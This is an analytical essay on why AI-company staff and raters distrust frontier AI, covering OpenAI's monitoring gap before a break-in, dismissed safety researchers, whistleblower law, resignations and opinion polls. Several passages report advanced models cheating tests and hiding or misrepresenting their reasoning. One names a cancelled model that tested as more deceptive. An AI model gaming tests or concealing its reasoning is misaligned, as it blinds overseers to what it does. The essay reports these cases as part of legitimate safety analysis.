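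The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's executives knew of a gap in monitoring before the break-in and gave the release date as a reason for going ahead. This is more direct than most evidence about commercial pressure, which tends to rely on employees' impressions of their managers' motives. But the published story doesn't identify which tests or models the employees meant. It also paraphrases the executives' reply, so readers can't check the wording or see what else the executives wrote. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which makes it more important to see the full messages, though the lawsuit is no reason to think the Times invented them.

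The emails also don't mention a rival, as far as the story shows, and a company can have other reasons to keep to a launch date. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He was giving an outsider's opinion of the company's security in general.

The schedule seems to have weakened a precaution during testing, which probably made the break-in more likely. The precaution concerned how safely OpenAI ran its tests rather than how long they lasted. A company under pressure can run every planned test and still save time by supervising them less closely, and the number of days it reports for testing will not show this.

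### Where employees can take a warning

An employee whose managers reject a warning can take it to someone more senior. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders advises its executives. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the executives and oversees the company's safety practices. A board committee is less directly responsible for meeting a launch date than the managers who set it, so it may be more willing to listen. But it meets less often, knows less about the details, and gets much of its information from those same managers.

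Raising safety concerns with OpenAI's leadership has not always worked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said that in 2023 he suggested to the chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" by spending more on safeguards and pushing less hard to release products. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that Kokotajlo recalled that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed.

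Reaching the board can be difficult as well. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff demanded it. An investigation into the dismissal ended in March 2024, and he rejoined the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Employees with damaging information about Altman would have had to risk him finding out that they had shared it.

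Regulators have legal powers that a board committee lacks, such as fining a company, but can use them only on complaints within their remit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, protects investors and does not judge whether an AI model is safe to release. Employees can also go to the press, as the testers of GPT-4o and o3 did. Publicity can make a company act quickly, but employees who speak to reporters may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Their accounts are therefore usually anonymous, which makes them hard for readers to check.

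### Agreements that kept former employees quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms also discouraged employees from speaking out after they left. They had to sign a non-disparagement agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, an article in the Croatian magazine Lider, explains that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was often the largest part of their pay.

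Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms. Altman admitted the exit documents had contained a clause about cancelling equity and said the company was changing it.

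These terms limit what anyone can conclude from the earlier silence of former staff. If speaking could mean losing a fortune, few people would be likely to complain even if many had serious worries. Those who did speak were either unusually worried or unusually willing to lose money, so they may not have been typical of their colleagues.

Whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC in July 2024, according to Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024), a Norwegian report based on a Reuters story. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators about the risks of its technology, and that the company had made employees give up their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing. The SEC declined to confirm whether it had received a complaint. The allegation suited this regulator because it concerned the agreements, so nobody had to prove that a model was dangerous.

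In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, including seven who had left, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They argued that governments had too little information about AI companies, which made employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

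The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board and with regulators.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who go public after the official channels have failed.

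The last request is the most contentious, because someone has to decide when the official channels have failed. The employee and the company would disagree about whether the company ignored the concern or considered it and reached a different view. The protection for trade secrets leads to a similar dispute, since details of a model's tests may be commercially sensitive but also necessary for an outsider to judge the warning. Both disputes arose again at OpenAI in 2026.

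### Three dismissals, two explanations

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July break-in. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine its models' behaviour during the break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for their investigation.

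OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a later statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

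The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

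In an October 29 letter to Altman, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it also removes messages that could prove the researchers innocent or guilty.

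The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control information about its models and security, particularly after a break-in. But it has not disclosed what the three former employees shared or which rule they broke, though this may be partly to protect their privacy. Both accounts could be partly true. If many employees talk too freely to outside researchers and the company punishes only its critics, the critics have broken a rule and the company has still retaliated against them. To check, an investigator would have to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things.

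The members of Congress asked some of the right questions. They wanted to know what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* had already reported two similar dismissals in 2024.

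The firings could discourage other employees, whatever the reason for them. In a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had previously been normal. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably avoid all similar conversations. This would seriously hinder external evaluators, who depend on employees to explain how the company trained a model and which records to look at. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Written rules on what staff may tell those assessors would reassure people more than a general promise not to retaliate.

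### What the law protects

Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a risky product launch. The company said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Whistleblower laws can make retaliation easier to prove, but they differ considerably in whom they cover and which warnings they protect.

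| Law | Whom it protects | What the warning must concern |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees and contractors, among others | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |
| Existing US federal laws | Mostly government employees, or private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing | Depends on the law |
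| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet passed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | A security vulnerability, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who complains about missing monitoring may struggle to argue that the danger is that great, especially before anything has happened. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The law protects only employees with safety duties, which leaves out the raters, who are mostly contractors, and probably many of the engineers who build the models.

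The EU's directive covers more people. It also shifts the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that she reported a breach and was then penalized, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. That would help the worker in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three researchers. She still has to report a breach of law, but seriously inadequate testing could count as one, because the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful models. The directive would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco, because American law governs her employment.

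The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector employees who warn about a danger. Sayidali and colleagues use the July break-in as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and told a government body, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected them, because the warning would have described a danger and not necessarily a crime.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. Its standard of a "substantial and specific" danger already applies to federal employees, so courts have experience with it. The bill would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also prevent companies from using advance agreements to send these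 disputes to private arbitration, out of public view.

Twenty-two organisations signed a letter supporting the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but it has moved slowly. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

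These laws protect the person who gives a warning, but they do not require the company to act on it. As far as the Times reported, the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives were not punished. The executives heard their warning and went ahead anyway. With stronger protection, the employees could have taken their concern to a government agency at less risk to their careers. This would have prevented the break-in only if the agency had the expertise to understand the problem and the power to make OpenAI monitor its tests.

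## Why do some people who build and grade AI distrust it?

Raters and employees of frontier companies both work on AI, but they distrust it for different reasons. Raters spend their days looking at wrong answers and doubt that anyone should rely on the product. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI seldom complain that the models work badly, and many are frightened by how capable they are. Some doubt that their employers will be careful enough with the next models.

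### Raters and wrong answers

In November 2025 the Guardian interviewed raters who tell their friends and families to avoid chatbots. They described short deadlines, vague instructions and medical questions they were not qualified to judge. Google replied that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly change its models. Amazon, whose Mechanical Turk site connects raters with clients, said workers there choose their own tasks. Raters who worked on Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, had already objected to two-minute deadlines on some tasks.

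The Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for the report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Most worked for contractors such as Telus and GlobalLogic, and many of those interviewed worked on Google projects. Their median pay was $15 an hour.

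About 69% of respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long. Another had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback.

Some workers said they earned nothing for time beyond the limit. A former worker on the platform Outlier described a job that gave workers two hours to attack a model until it misbehaved, with no pay for those who failed. This is a poor way to test safety, because failed attacks also provide useful information about the model. Paying only for success gives workers a reason to try easy attacks and avoid subtle ones.

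In the survey, 46% of workers said that at least several times a week they get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. The survey's figure of 87% for workers who regularly get such tasks overstates the problem, because it counts everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37% who answered "sometimes".

This matters most for medical answers. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it began telling them to rate the parts they understood. One rater in Arkansas complained that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called the advice "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology concluded in a 2013 guideline that ginkgo extract probably helps with the condition. The model may have overstated the case, but the rater seems to have been wrong too, as one would expect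 when people without medical training judge medical answers.

Bad ratings do more harm when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. If five raters judge independently and the majority wins, they will be right about 84% of the time, and 15 raters will be right about 95% of the time. This partly supports Google's reply, since a company that combines many ratings can tolerate a lot of careless ones. But if a five-minute limit leads most raters to prefer whichever answer sounds more confident, adding more raters won't correct the error.

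There are reasons to discount the raters' accounts somewhat. Their job is to find mistakes, often in versions of a model that the public never sees, so they may come to think the released model is less reliable than it is. They also see only a small part of the process and would not necessarily know if a company later asked doctors to check the same answers.

The survey has weaknesses. The union tested the questionnaire on its members and then spread it through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. The union also wants to organise these workers and raise their pay. Some of the writing is careless, with 31% described as "nearly a quarter". The published questions concern working conditions and risks to society (74% worried about disinformation) rather than whether respondents trust chatbots. One GlobalLogic worker's advice to the public about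 chatbots was to "double-check everything they tell you", which is much milder than telling people to avoid them.

The testimony about time limits is more convincing than the percentages, because people at different contractors described the same problem. One recalled a manager warning staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the contractor had not yet secured the project. This pressure came from contractors competing for Google's business, so it would probably continue even if Google had no rival in AI.

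### Employees and powerful models

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human.

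Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had equity in OpenAI. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that in the future a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

Coxon can call Anthropic irresponsible and still say that it has not compromised safety because he objects to the project itself. He thinks it is reckless to build superintelligence in a race, however well a company tests the model it is about to sell. His resignation is good evidence that a knowledgeable person finds the race dangerous, but it is not evidence that Anthropic shortened a test.

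Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of this but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. But he thought the risk from current models was low and that the company was trying its best.

Hubinger and Coxon have similar fears and disagree mostly about what a worried company should do. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Anthropic's taking part might make the outcome safer if the staff are right about their rivals, but it makes things worse if they are wrong or if it leads everyone else to go faster. Neither man's experience inside the company settles this, because the answer depends largely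 on how other companies would behave if Anthropic slowed down.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote, "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck. According to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), he wanted companies to report near-misses as well as incidents, and to have independent assessors confirm that they met minimum standards.

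David Robinson was closer to the testing than either of them. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. According to The Indian Express, he wrote in an October 3 essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment. He argued that it makes occasional failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him proposing that companies rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that they not build much more capable systems until new science can ensure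 that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

The comparison with aviation supports Robinson's argument less than it seems to, because such industries also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that they learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson answers that losing control of an AI system could be irreversible and much worse than any single meltdown, so there might be no chance to learn from it. This is persuasive for the most extreme risks, but much less so for the ordinary failures that make up most of what companies fix after a release.

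OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which gives the reply some support. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. The firm may help explain the publicity, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. His job gives his view of OpenAI's habits more weight than most, although a judgment about a company's culture is harder to check than a claim about a particular test.

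### Models that staff do not want to release

By late November, some employees had gone beyond asking for more careful testing. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios story, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The story drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

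The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at cheating to pass them. The most advanced internal models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it, which weakens one of the main ways researchers monitor them. If that is accurate, more time for testing would have limited benefit, because the testers could not rely on what they saw.

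Several employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, or felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

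One proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit only through products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The objection is fair, since an unreleased prototype was the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but fewer outsiders could see what the models do.

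The companies' leaders have accepted much of the criticism. Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which republished a New York Times story. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, and that OpenAI said it had already paused some internal training. Executives and worried employees therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether a company should slow down before its rivals do.

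### Leave or stay?

In an open letter on October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of preparing the next model for release (Bengio, 2026). He compared his readers with his younger self, who had avoided thinking about the dangers of his research so that he could keep doing work he loved.

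Bengio has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". He also conceded that people have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

Another reason to stay is bargaining power. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, helped announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Wiblin explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this leverage comes from companies' fear that their staff will see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. On this view, the threat to leave is useful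 partly because most staff haven't left yet.

If the most cautious tenth of a safety team resigns, the company will still test its next model, but with a less cautious team. The departures help only if they make up for that loss of caution by slowing the company down, persuading a government to act or strengthening an outside group.

OpenAI's record supports both sides. Executives set aside the emails about missing monitoring, but they later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. If everyone worried about these problems had already left, there might have been nobody to run those tests or insist that the company act on the results. But Robinson thought it was nearly impossible to change the company from inside because everything moved so fast.

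Benton's choice was a compromise, because an evaluator at METR can speak more freely than a company's employee but can see only the internal evidence the company agrees to show. For someone whose main worry is that the public doesn't know enough, this is probably a better use of inside experience than silence or a single resignation letter. It is less suited to someone who can improve the safeguards directly.

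### Which complaints are about speed?

People leave AI companies for different reasons, though newspapers often group these departures together. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered two resignations from February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would encourage the company to manipulate users who had confided in the chatbot. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values governed its actions. Gizmodo linked Caitlin Kalinowski's departure from OpenAI to the company's deal with the Pentagon, but she wrote that she had deep respect for Altman and the team.

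A simple way to separate the complaints is to ask whether more time for testing would answer them.

| Who | Main complaint | Would more testing time answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Short deadlines, poor training and low pay | Partly, if raters got some of the extra time |
| Jan Leike (OpenAI, left 2024) | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Partly |
| Zoë Hitzig (OpenAI) | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
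| Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic) | Global dangers, and values that did not govern actions | Probably not |
| Caitlin Kalinowski (OpenAI) | The Pentagon deal | No |
| Joe Benton (Anthropic) | Competition makes every company neglect safety | Partly |
| Jacob Coxon (Anthropic) | The race to superintelligence | Mostly not |
| David Robinson (OpenAI) | Too little care between launches | Partly |

A longer test schedule alone would not satisfy anyone in the table. Robinson comes closest, but he also wanted new science before companies build much more capable systems. Counting everyone who left "over safety" would therefore overstate the evidence that tests are rushed. The resignations are better evidence that staff worry about where the companies are heading.

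### How representative are they?

People who resign in public or agree to interviews are a self-selected group. An employee who thinks the testing is fine has little reason to call a reporter, and a reporter would have little reason to write about that view. People who leave may also describe their reasons in a way that reflects well on them.

Readers also can't check anonymous accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them in July 2026, judging by LinkedIn profiles. Even if all of Axios's two dozen sources were employees, which the story does not establish, they would be about 0.15% of the total. Nearly all employees could share their alarm, or only a small, unhappy minority. The sources might still be right, since a few researchers who had tested the models would know more about them than thousands of colleagues who had not.

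The largest group of named employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that had 1,171 signatures at one point and later passed 1,200. It warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count of signatures by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

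| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The signers asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not accuse their employers of anything, so these shares do not measure distrust. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement. Anthropic had the highest share of signers of the three companies, but it may attract people who worry about AI. Many of those who did not sign may never have seen the statement, or may have worked in sales or accounting. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than the rest.

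Publicity is an even worse guide to what staff think. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's nearly identical post in 2024 had 6.1 million. The difference reflects public interest, and perhaps the Hugging Face break-in, more than any change in how many employees agreed.

Public statements can also understate how common distrust is, because current employees risk their jobs if they speak, and many own equity whose value depends on the company's reputation. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave staff another reason to be discreet. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to the Irish Times. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said researchers had long kept quiet because they were afraid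 of seeming alarmist. If so, some of the statements that followed came from people who had been worried for years and now found it easier to say so.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If an employee has documents showing that managers skipped a safety check, they are evidence even if her colleagues are happy with the company. But a handful of interviews can't establish that "many" staff distrust their company. Researchers who forecast extinction know better than outsiders how quickly the models are improving, but their forecasts also depend on what governments and other companies will do, which they have much less of an advantage in predicting.

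A survey of randomly chosen staff would be far more informative than another open letter. Anthropic has surveyed its employees about what they expect AI to achieve, but someone can expect a great deal from AI and still distrust the company building it. A useful survey would be anonymous and run by an outside organisation. It would ask staff whether, in the past year, they had seen a safety test shortened or weakened to meet a launch date, and whether they would feel safe reporting it. It would report the answers of people who run safety tests separately, because most employees of an AI company have never seen one.

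## Does insiders' distrust lower public trust?

Most Americans lacked confidence in AI companies before the resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026, and polls since then have found little change in how people see AI. Insiders' warnings may have lowered trust somewhat, but polls can't separate their effect from that of the many other events in the same months. The few relevant experiments suggest that warnings make people more worried about AI, although none tested what happens when an employee criticises a company.

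### Trust in products, companies and governments

Many people use AI without trusting it much. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 randomly selected US adults, only 21% said they trusted information from AI at least most of the time. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that this share had hardly changed since April 2025, although the share who used AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. People who don't fully trust a chatbot can still find it useful if they check its answers.

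In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). But over that period, the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

Fewer people say they trust AI companies when a survey question sets a stricter standard for trust. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. A person might think a company behaves responsibly and still not want it to make such decisions alone.

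Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Comparing this with Pew's 59% doesn't show that trust fell between February and September, because Pew asked about companies, Quinnipiac asked about their leaders, and the two polls offered different answers to choose from. Quinnipiac also gave no earlier figure for the same question.

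In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% of people supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This support for regulation doesn't show that 86% distrust the companies, since people who trust a restaurant can also favour hygiene inspections. It doesn't show that they trust the government either. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

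### Distrust before the resignations

Many Americans were suspicious of technology companies long before the recent warnings. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that less than a third of Americans thought technology companies did the right thing most of the time, and more than half thought they had too much power. People still trusted those companies more than they trusted governments to manage AI.

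The longest regular series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who are more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. It was 52% in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

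The jump came in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, when millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time. AI researchers also warned publicly about extinction that year, which may have had some influence. But the resignations at OpenAI in May 2024, including Jan Leike's, had no visible effect. That August, Pew found that 51% of people were more concerned than excited, one point lower than the year before. However, the question is about AI in daily life, so someone could lose all trust in OpenAI and still give the same answer.

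Quinnipiac found that the share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Two insiders had resigned publicly in February, but the rise was measured over nearly a year, during which the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56% to 70%.

Even without researchers resigning, people had other reasons to distrust AI companies. CBS News reported on a May 2026 survey in which 2,064 adults were asked why companies were encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers.

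### Staff, experts and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic's staff and the US public expect from AI. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic between August 11 and 23, 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff between August 9 and 12. The two groups roughly agreed about what AI could already do but expected very different things from the next few years.

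| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? (share answering yes) | 39% | 91% |
| How much of your own work will AI be able to do by 2030? (average, people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? (share answering yes, people with jobs) | 5% | More than half |
| Does a work task take a quarter of the time or less with AI? (share answering yes, people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

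Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The relationship was similar in both groups, so they probably have similar theories of how AI affects jobs. They mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, perhaps because Anthropic's staff use the strongest models every day.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, and Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers to match the whole workforce, according to 9bow's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The 1,334 staff who answered were about a quarter of the workforce, judging by the LinkedIn count from July, and the most enthusiastic may have been the most likely to answer.

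The public could also answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The 39% is a share of only the people who gave an opinion. As a share of everyone asked, it would be between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The bigger problem for measuring trust is that these questions are only about expectations. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable. The employer also ran the staff poll, which matters less for a question about scientific discoveries than it would for one about whether managers rush safety tests.

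Experts outside the companies are more positive about AI than the public, but they also have doubts about its oversight. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared a survey of 5,410 US adults from August 2024 with a survey of AI experts. The experts were far more optimistic about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, but both groups wanted more personal control over AI and feared that government regulation would be too weak.

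The public therefore hears from an unusual selection of experts. Even accurate news about the resignations of September 2026 could lead someone who knows nothing else about the field to think specialists are generally more pessimistic about AI than everyone else, although in 2024 they were much more optimistic.

### What happens when people read a warning?

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other news because researchers randomly choose who sees the warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest relevant study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

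Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from current harms such as biased decisions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current ones. Overall, participants were much more concerned about current risks than catastrophic ones.

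This experiment is good evidence that even a headline can make people more worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about trust in AI companies, because a person can think a technology is dangerous and still believe its makers are handling it well. The experiment varied which effects of AI the headlines described but not who gave the warning, so it can't show whether an employee is more convincing than a professor or a journalist.

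A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), measured opinions before and after an event at Harvard University. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The reported strength of this evidence, 512 to 1, is the figure for nine people all moving in the same direction (2 to the power of 9 is 512), so this group probably had only about 15 people. The few attendees who called themselves experts changed their estimates only downwards.

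The event had no comparison group, and its audience already leaned towards agreement. Afterwards, 96% of those who answered both surveys thought AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably easier to persuade about it than people who see a headline by chance.

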